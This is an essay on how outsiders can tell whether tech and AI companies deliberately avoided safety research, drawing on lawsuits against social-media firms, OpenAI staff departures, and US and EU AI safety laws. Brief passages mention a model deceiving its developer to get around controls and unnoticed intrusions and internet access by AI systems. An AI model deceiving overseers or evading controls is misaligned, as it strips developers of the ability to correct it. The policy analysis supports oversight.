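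## Telling deliberate avoidance from ordinary neglect

If OpenAI hasn't run a long trial of how ChatGPT affects people's wellbeing, its managers may fear the results, or they may have spent their time on other things. Outsiders see the same gap either way, so they need further evidence to work out the reason.

### A ladder of proof

Suppose a chatbot company has no figures on whether heavy use makes people depressed. The evidence that it avoided finding out could be very weak or very strong, roughly in this order, which takes in three of the signs from the tobacco files:

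1. *A gap exists.* Outsiders can't find a result, and the company confirms that it has none.
2. *The study was feasible.* A university or a rival has done something similar.
3. *Someone asked for it.* Doctors wrote to the company or, better, one of its own researchers proposed the study.
4. *The company measured comparable things.* It surveyed the same users every month to find out whether they liked the product.
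5. *Work stopped after a bad result.* A pilot found more depression among heavy users, and the company cancelled the full study.
6. *A record gives legal or public-relations reasons.* A manager wrote that the results would help people suing the company.

Feasible studies that nobody has done are very common, so a case that rests only on the first two steps is weak. How much the fourth step adds depends on how similar the measurements are. Counting daily logins is far easier than measuring depression, so a company that only counts logins may have a good excuse. But if it already sends users a satisfaction survey, it could add the two questions doctors use to initially screen for depression, so cost and short staffing would be poor explanations for leaving them out.

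Stopping after a bad result is suspicious only if the company would have continued after a good one. If a company ran ten pilots with good results and ten with bad ones, then followed up nine of the good ones but only three of the bad, budget cuts would be an unlikely explanation. A single cancelled pilot, such as Meta's Project Mercury, can't establish a pattern, and it may have had a real flaw. In that case, an investigator should check whether the company overlooked the same flaw in pilots whose results it liked.

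A written reason for avoiding a study is very strong evidence of deliberate avoidance, but the lack of one is very weak evidence against it. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company deliberately avoided a study. Suppose also that investigators find a damaging memo in 10% of cases of avoidance and in 0.5% of cases of neglect, where a lawyer happened to write something similar. Finding a memo would then raise the probability of avoidance to 83%, while finding none would lower it only to about 18%.

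The steps also need separate sources. If one angry former employee is the only source for the request, the pilot and the reason for cancelling it, the case for deliberate avoidance depends entirely on whether that person is right.

### Innocent explanations

Each of the usual explanations for a missing study implies something else about the company that an investigator can check.

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | Evidence of avoidance |
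|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company also cut studies that would probably have flattered it | It turned down an outside team that offered to do the study for free |
| No valid measure | Staff tried several measures and recorded why they failed | It publishes good news based on the same kind of measure |
| Privacy | It keeps staff away from users' conversations for every purpose | Staff read conversations to improve the product, and nobody considered asking for volunteers |
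| Research ethics | An ethics board rejected the design | The board suggested a safer design, and the company ignored it |
| Dangerous information | It ran the test and showed the result to a government | It gives the same excuse for harmless figures, such as how lonely its users are |
| Short staffing | It advertised the job and did the study after filling it | It moved the researchers to other work after their first findings |
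| Departments that don't share what they know | Managers acted soon after learning what another team had | A manager told the teams not to share |

An explanation for missing safety data can stop being true. For example, a support team may hold thousands of complaints about distress that the safety team has never heard of. If somebody tells both teams about this in January and nobody has combined their records by December, poor communication no longer explains the gap.

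Ordinary neglect should affect studies likely to flatter a company about as often as those likely to embarrass it, but neglect also follows commercial priorities. A company that consistently studies subscriptions but never depression may just care more about money. The fairest comparison is therefore between two studies that cost about the same and would do equally little for sales, one likely to bring good news and the other bad.

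Motives can also be mixed. Suppose a company skips a $500,000 study that it would have paid for if it had expected a result worth advertising. The cost was a real concern, but fear of the result was the deciding factor.

### Comparing public statements with internal records

The strongest method is to compare what a firm tells the public about a risk with the firm's own records. The records may contradict the statement, support it, or show that the firm never checked. The firm can't easily dismiss measurements it made itself. The records can also provide evidence for several steps of the ladder at once, such as what the firm measured, who asked for more and why managers refused.

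Peter Chapman and Matt Steinberg of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have done this for four social media companies. *Measuring Risk* (February 2026) covered Meta and TikTok, and *Measuring Risk II* (July 2026) covered Snap and YouTube.

The public statements come from the companies' 2025 risk assessments under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess risks each year, including those to children's mental health, and to take effective measures against them. The internal records come from American lawsuits, mainly a long filing by school districts, company documents and reports by expert witnesses. The July study also used sworn testimony. Chapman and Steinberg selected safety measures that the companies described in the European assessments and looked for internal figures on whether people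 used them and whether they worked.

| Company | Public claim | Internal record |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Screen-time tools help users manage their time | About 1.5% of users had adopted screen-time breaks |
| Meta | Parents can supervise teenagers through its Family Center | 0.38% of young American Instagram users were enrolled in March 2025 |
| Meta | Special tools identify suspicious accounts | In one day in 2022, Instagram recommended 1.4 million suspect adult accounts to minors |
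| Snap | Its own Family Center is a central safety measure | 0.33% of teenage users were enrolled |
| YouTube | Reminders to take a break or go to bed encourage healthy habits | Staff wrote that they "don't know if" the reminders "work" |

Even without a study of results, low enrolment limits how much harm a tool could be preventing. If 0.33% of teenagers are enrolled in Snap's tool and they face the same risks as other teenagers, it can prevent at most 0.33% of the harm. A Snap employee wrote that the first goal had been a feature "we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

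TikTok did measure whether its tools reduced use. According to documents quoted in the lawsuits, its leaders would accept a fall of up to 5% in the time that groups such as minors and heavy users spent on the app. Chapman and Steinberg calculate that this limit allowed a reduction of about 12 minutes a day for a teenager who used the app for four hours. One expert witness reported that TikTok's experiments had found reductions of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

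In most of these cases, the companies had collected the figures but left them out of their public assessments. YouTube's reminders are an exception, since its staff added that they "haven't looked too deeply". TikTok's experiments suggest that a study of the reminders was feasible, and YouTube had measured comparable things, such as the 8% rise in desktop viewing time when it introduced autoplay in 2015.

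Chapman and Steinberg conclude that YouTube chose not to look. The quotation doesn't prove this, because it comes from a discussion of goals for teenagers' wellbeing in 2025, and staff who list what they don't know may be planning to find out. The records also at least partly contradict Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that YouTube avoided looking into such problems. By 2019 YouTube knew how many teenagers watched after midnight on school nights, and had asked young users whether it cut into their sleep.

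Snap is the clearest example of a company not collecting data. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, testified that it employed no full-time mental health researchers and relied on outside experts. Its head of user research testified that her team had never studied mental health and that the company had never researched addiction or anxiety. Yet Snap studied Streaks, which count the consecutive days two users have sent each other pictures, closely enough to know that their use peaked at age 16. An internal engineering document described the result as "a compulsive behavioral pattern".

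The testimony shows that Snap did not do the studies, though it measured comparable things. Chapman and Steinberg write that the company chose to avoid the research, but they cite no proposal that Snap rejected and no record of its reasons. Snap also did some related work, including surveys of young people's wellbeing online and research that recommended letting users turn off notifications during school hours.

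The method also depends on what litigants choose to make public, and lawyers choosing a few figures from thousands will pick damaging ones. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that most of the documents released by February supported the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies had not had a full chance to reply. The source for Snap's 0.33% is still sealed, and the published filing doesn't give the date the figure was measured. Many of the other records are several years old or cover only Americans, while the risk assessments cover Europeans in 2025.

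Figures taken out of context are easy to misread. *Measuring Risk* presumes that the 10 million users who spent more than six hours a day on TikTok were American minors. But it also reports that nearly 9 million American minors spent more than three and a half hours a day there, so 10 million of them can't have spent more than six. TikTok called the six-hour users the 99th percentile. If they were the top 1%, TikTok had a billion users in total, so the figure probably covers the whole world.

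Data missing from a public assessment may also have been redacted. Snap measured how common self-harm content was in 2023 and 2025, but the results are blacked out in the published version, so regulators may know more than the public does.

### OpenAI's economists

No court has released comparable files on an AI developer's research, so the best-known dispute over such research relies largely on what staff told reporters. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises an investigation of the dispute by WIRED. When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he wrote in a farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses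 and preferred to publish favourable findings, such as an estimate that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But because the company also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean OpenAI should help solve the problems it causes, which is reasonable, or that it should delay publishing embarrassing findings.

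According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control. This reporting line gave Lehane, who was responsible for OpenAI's image, authority over its economists, but it doesn't show how he used that authority.

In spring 2026 The New York Times reported a more specific accusation from anonymous sources, who said that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects: AI's effects on the environment, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told the newspaper, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." The blogger Saunders discusses the accusation at length in *AI Politics 13*.

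At least some of these studies were feasible. In September 2025 OpenAI had published a large study of ChatGPT use, whose authors included Cunningham and Chatterji. It estimated from users' first names that an earlier gender gap had closed. So OpenAI was willing to publish on that subject, at least when the findings were favorable. Long-run forecasting is much harder, and Saunders accepts that reasonable researchers might have thought it premature.

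Somebody at OpenAI evidently wanted the research, or there would have been nothing to stop. Legislators deciding who should pay for data centres' electricity would also have found the company's own figures useful. OpenAI measured comparable things too. Its estimate of time saved relied on workers' own reports, so it had little basis for dismissing an equally rough survey about lost work as too subjective.

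The case is much weaker on the last two steps of the ladder. None of these accounts describes a project that stopped after a bad result. Saunders thinks OpenAI started the gender study and dropped it. Saunders also thinks OpenAI produced long-run forecasts but kept them private, which would be suppression. The WIRED allegations are also mainly about suppression, since they describe reluctance to publish findings that already existed.

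The reported reason does concern publicity. The Times's anonymous sources described a rule against releasing anything about a problem until OpenAI had a solution. If the rule exists, it could eventually keep data from being collected too, because an economist has less reason to start a study of job losses if they expect it to stay private. But nobody has shown that this happened.

Some research goes unpublished for ordinary reasons. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, complained that he couldn't publish on everything that mattered to him. He said this was because the company had become so prominent that people reviewed its publications from many angles. Such review could also slow down work favourable to the company.

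TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused or cut funding for projects other than language models, and that the teams behind its image and video generators lacked resources. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that the company remained committed to long-term research. The image and video generators were not embarrassing to OpenAI, so it evidently underfunds some projects for commercial reasons. But a shortage of money for video models does not explain well why it dropped a study of ChatGPT's users, because such a study needs relatively little computing power.

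OpenAI has also published economic research with results unfavorable to it. In 2025 it compared AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, and the best-performing model came from its rival Anthropic. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. How independent they are depends on whether they can publish without OpenAI's approval.

The dispute makes it fairly likely that concern for OpenAI's image affected what its economists could publish, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI stopped them from finding things out.

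### The departures of October 2026

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he should know a lot about which tests were missing. He announced his resignation in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay at length. Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees periodic failures, which grow as its systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear power plants and busy airports do.

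OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company was improving its security and monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

The quoted passages don't name a test that OpenAI refused to run. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". If that is right, it is better evidence of neglect than of deliberate avoidance. Pusateri's reply doesn't show which it was, because a company can pause training and still leave a particular harm unstudied.

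Two days before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation had confirmed the misconduct. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

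The three fired researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until then. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns.

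Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he said the kind of information the dismissed researchers had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal. The case would be relevant to suppression if the information was a safety result that OpenAI had kept quiet, whereas most companies would object to sharing the design of an unreleased model. Without knowing which it was, outsiders can't treat the dismissals as evidence that OpenAI hid or avoided research, and OpenAI's statement doesn't prove that it did neither.

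Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make future cases harder to investigate, because researchers who fear losing their jobs may stop putting awkward proposals in writing.

### What whistleblowers can and cannot show

Whistleblowers are most useful when they can point to a document. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in left a record of what they asked for and when. A whistleblower can also tell a court or regulator which files to demand and explain what a vague phrase in the minutes meant to the people at the meeting.

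Details are uncertain without the original document. eWeek quotes Cunningham's farewell message as saying "de facto advocacy arm", while TechBriefly quotes it as saying "informal promotional entity", so at least one of them misquoted him. The difference is small here, but in a memo about cancelling a study, a few words could determine whether the stated reason was legal or scientific.

Former employees also know only part of what happened. A researcher whose manager refuses a study may never learn whether the manager feared lawsuits or lacked the budget. People who quit in protest are not a random sample of staff, and those who stay may be satisfied with the company or afraid to criticise it. Money can also influence what people say, so criticism is a little more credible from someone who still holds shares and would lose money by damaging the company.

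It is hardest to prove that researchers stopped proposing studies because they knew managers would refuse. Suppose managers refuse five proposals on depression in one year. The next year researchers make only one, which managers also refuse, and the year after that they make none. An investigator who counted refusals would see them fall to zero and might conclude that the company had become more open to the subject.

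If nobody proposed a study, there is no rejected budget or cancelled contract to find. The best way to confirm that the study wasn't done is to ask the person who would have run it, as lawyers did with Snap's head of user research. Her sworn answer showed that her team hadn't done the work, but not whether anyone had wanted to do it.

Some indirect evidence may remain. Old research plans show which subjects disappeared, and launch checklists show which harms staff had to consider. Guidance on how to write about risks can reveal what lawyers worried about. Investigators can also ask former researchers which studies they wanted to do but never wrote up, and why. If several people who left in different years and haven't discussed it with each other all name the same subject, it was probably off limits, although they may not know who decided that.

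## Writing rules that reward looking for harm

Once researchers have stopped proposing studies, an investigator has little left to find. Lawmakers can act earlier by requiring companies to do the studies, or at least to record why they didn't. Most American AI safety laws require companies only to report what they know, which may be very little if they haven't looked for harm.

### What each kind of rule demands

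| Rule | Can a company comply by not looking? |
|---|---|
| Report what you find | Yes. If it never detects an incident, it has nothing to report |
| Publish your safety plan | Largely. It can plan very few tests, though it may then have to run those |
| Run specified tests | Not for those tests, but it can ignore every harm they don't cover |
| Keep records | Yes, if it must record only what it notices. No, if it must also record which tests it skipped and why |
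| Admit outside testers | Not for anything the testers have the time and access to examine |

Rules can combine these duties. Under REACH, for example, a chemical company must submit safety data or justify leaving them out.

### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates advanced AI models and has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state "within 15 days of discovering" it. The law doesn't specify how hard the developer must look for incidents.

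New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The State Senate's text gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company that has seen the facts therefore can't delay its report by declining to call the event an incident. The rule could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw but underestimated early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in. It wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's intrusions, which nobody at the company noticed for months.

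Many failures fall outside these laws. Most of the events that count as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If nobody is hurt, an incident generally counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, and a chatbot that slowly made one heavy user in a hundred more depressed certainly wouldn't.

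SB 53 doesn't list tests that a developer must run. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters such as assessing dangerous abilities and using outside testers. New York's version is slightly stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have required extensive testing before and after launch but was vetoed by Governor Newsom.

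When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework. A framework with no tests would be hard to defend, but one with a few easy tests might comply. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The word "any" apparently allows a company that made no assessment to send nothing.

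A published promise to test has legal force. California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, and the developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. But the fines are small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York and Illinois. A hard cybersecurity test can cost $2 million to build, so a developer might save money by skipping one it had promised, even if it was certain to be caught, though it would still have to explain itself to customers.

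The Illinois law, SB 315, adds an annual independent audit starting in January 2028. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the signed law in similar terms. The auditor can see unredacted documents and could discover that a developer never ran a promised test, but doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the developer promised enough.

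The incident-reporting rule is in a different section of the Illinois law, so the audit may cover it only indirectly, through the developer's own plan for identifying incidents. From January 2027, when the Act takes effect, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to suspect one.

New York dropped a proposed audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the state's new AI office can impose "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could use this power to ask each developer how much of its models' use it monitors.

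Congress may replace some of these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would set one national standard and require audits and incident reports, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### Counting referrals from companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, including those run by companies too small to be covered by SB 53. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made and describe their procedures, and the state will publish the data.

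A company with poor detection software will report a reassuringly low number of referrals, so the count needs to come with an estimate of how many users the software misses.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't require them to measure whether the chatbot made anyone better or worse, or to publish how accurate their methods are. Unlike the three laws on advanced models, it lets people injured by a violation sue the operator, so a court may eventually decide what counts as measuring properly.

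### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission's *Recital 114* says they should do this testing particularly before a model first goes on the market. They must also "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents.

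Article 55 doesn't list the harms to test for, but the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names some. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply, and those who sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. OpenAI signed the Code a few months after removing persuasion from its own framework. A regulator can therefore ask OpenAI for tests of large-scale manipulation that its framework no longer requires.

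The Code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions, for a model "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could become common if evaluators remain as overstretched as they were in 2026. Even when outside evaluators test a model, the public may not see the results, because developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries.

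These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It now can, despite a recent delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

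Enforcement has started slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). One outside report recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article).

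### Seven remedies

Ezell and Bucknall group possible reforms into seven categories. Other industries have tried versions of most of them.

*Liability that doesn't depend on knowledge.* In the liability example, the company began testing when harm it didn't know about cost it 50 instead of 15. American employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not they were at fault, and in 1989 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that over a fifth more workers would die on the job without this system. The system works less well for diseases that develop slowly, because workers struggle to prove what caused them. People harmed gradually by chatbots would face the same problem.

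*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes holding developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and making insurance compulsory. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power, where Trout argues that insurers act partly as regulators by monitoring plants and advising on how to prevent losses. Insurance also matters because a developer might be unable to pay for a disaster. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over users' misuse if they join a private oversight scheme. A protected developer would have less reason to look for misuse unless the scheme required it.

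*Privilege or immunity for safety reports.* In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a landing instruction, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. American regulators then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations, though not for accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

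*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends something similar for AI, with a government database and bulletins that share the lessons. But voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. A pilot also notices a near miss from the cockpit, but an AI developer may have no monitoring to detect a failure, and then immunity for reporting it doesn't help.

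*Compulsory experiments.* In 2008, after studies linked a diabetes drug to heart attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an unacceptable increase in heart risk. Most of the resulting trials found no such increase. Saxagliptin raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%, while empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38% in a trial of about 7,000 patients. Nobody could have been sure of either result without a large trial. The objections are that such trials are expensive and that regulators must choose the right question. A trial of a chatbot feature would cost much less than a drug trial, but the developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

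*Outside assessment.* Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The Illinois law bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but it lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, so a developer could quietly favour auditors who ask few questions. The main objections to outside assessment are that there are too few experts and that giving them access to unreleased models creates security risks.

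Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds they studied in American healthcare, where whistleblowers can win large rewards, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no rewards, but it bans retaliation and makes the employer prove that it had another reason for punishing someone. It protects staff who work on critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or their managers, but not to journalists or outside safety groups. Whistleblowers can't reveal data that nobody collected, but they can reveal that the company broke a promise to collect it.

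Outside researchers need protection too, since companies can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its public websites and promised them legal protection, and they found 138 valid security flaws. AI developers could make the same promise to people who test chatbots in good faith. Developers may reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so most proposals require testers to follow set rules. Testing from outside can't replace access to logs. Since October 2025, EU law has let approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, but the law doesn't cover chatbots in general.

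*Limits on confidentiality.* For years, Roche resisted giving outside researchers its full reports on the flu drug Tamiflu. When Tom Jefferson and colleagues analysed them in 2014, they found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Governments had already spent billions stockpiling it. The American AI laws keep individual incident reports from the public, who will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California. Some secrecy is justified, because a report on how a model helped someone make a weapon could help somebody else make one. A company that expects to publish everything may also test less, as the economic models of disclosure predict.

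If a developer had to register each safety study before starting it, it couldn't run ten tests and reveal only the two that went well. American medicine moved towards this in 2000, when a public trial register opened. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large government-funded trials on heart disease and found that 57% of those published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall. Registration does little about studies that nobody starts, and it could discourage exploratory work if staff had to register every quick check.

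### Should internal research stay out of court?

The hardest choice is whether to protect a company's own safety research from discovery in lawsuits. Protection might lead companies to do more research, but people harmed by their products could lose the evidence they need to win in court.

In the liability example, privilege makes things worse by removing the company's reason to fix a defect it finds. If the company could keep its test result out of court, nobody could prove that it knew about the defect, so it would pay 15 for the harm instead of 100. That is less than the 40 it would spend on the fix. Without privilege, it would fix any defect it found.

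Privilege works better for an ambiguous study. Suppose a survey costs 1 and the company would learn things worth 4 from it. There is also a 30% chance of finding that heavy users are more depressed, without learning why. That finding would cost the company 20 in lawsuits and give it nothing specific to fix. The expected lawsuit cost is 6, so the company would lose 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 on average and doesn't run the survey. Privilege removes the lawsuit cost, so the company would gain 4 − 1 = 3 by running it.

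We don't know which case is more common among AI developers. The tobacco files and Meta's emails are reasons to be cautious about broad privilege, which would probably have kept much of that evidence from juries and the public.

American law on patient safety offers a compromise. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to specialist organisations, and patients suing them generally can't obtain those analyses. But the protection doesn't cover original medical records. By 2019 more than half of general hospitals used these organisations, and nearly all of those hospitals found them valuable. Their approval doesn't show that the protection made patients safer. Courts have also disagreed about which records are protected.

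A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of distress among users while leaving the conversations open to discovery, subject to privacy safeguards. Plaintiffs could then pay their own experts to repeat the analysis. The rule could require the developer to send the result to a regulator, and the protection could expire after two years. A developer should also lose the protection if it publicly claims that no evidence of harm exists while using the privilege to hide some. These conditions would deter some companies, but an unconditional privilege mainly helps those that don't intend to act on what they find.

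### Narrow reports and thorough records

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, argued for narrow incident reporting. There are good practical reasons for it. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts for signs of internet access, its first scan flagged 9.2 million, only a handful of which mattered. If the law had required a report on each one, each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit would have had about 256,000 to read. Broad reporting can also penalize the companies with the best monitoring, because they find more failures to report. And reports sent before anyone understands an incident may mislead people or reveal a security weakness.

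But narrow reporting omits near misses, which have been useful in aviation because nobody was hurt. It also gives regulators no information about companies that don't look for harm.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues for requiring documentation, citing nuclear regulation as a way to prevent "strategic overlooking" of risks. A developer would have to record which harms it considered, which tests it ran and why it rejected others. It would not have to give the government most of these records unless asked. The records would include much of the evidence that is now hardest to find, such as requests for studies and the reasons for refusing them.

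Documentation has its own weakness, because lawyers can give every decision the same cautious explanation. It is most useful when an inspector can pick a few decisions at random and question the people who made them. A law could also combine the two approaches by requiring urgent reports only for serious incidents, along with detailed records of everything the developer chose not to examine.

### A checklist for a drafter

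SB 53's incident rule is a useful clause to practise on. It requires a developer to report "any critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

1. *What must a company do if it finds nothing?* Under this clause, nothing. It should have to report how much use it monitored, even when it found no incidents.
2. *Does the duty begin only when the company knows?* Yes, it begins on discovery. American consumer product rules are stricter, and treat a manufacturer as knowing what it would have learned by investigating complaints with due care.
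3. *Does the rule cover the harm people are worried about?* It covers some catastrophes, but not depression or bad medical advice that harms people one at a time.
4. *Can anyone check?* The state reviews reports and can receive them from the public, but this clause gives no inspector access to logs.
5. *Does a company with better monitors look worse?* It may, because the clause doesn't ask what share of incidents each company detects.
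6. *Is complying cheaper than not looking?* Perhaps not, since good monitoring can cost far more than $1 million and a company with no monitoring may not break this rule at all.

A better clause might read:

> A large frontier developer shall take reasonable steps to detect critical safety incidents in public use, internal use and testing. It shall report an incident within 15 days of the date it discovered the incident or would have discovered it by taking those steps. Every three months, whether or not it found any incidents, it shall report what share of each kind of use it monitored, what share of known failures its monitors missed in tests, and how it measured both.

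The new wording would cause arguments about what counts as reasonable, so the regulator would need to publish examples. The rule would also need an exception for conversations that a developer has promised not to store, though the developer should still report how much of its product's use falls under that exception. To cover psychological harm, lawmakers would have to change the definition of an incident or, better, write a separate duty to run outcome studies.
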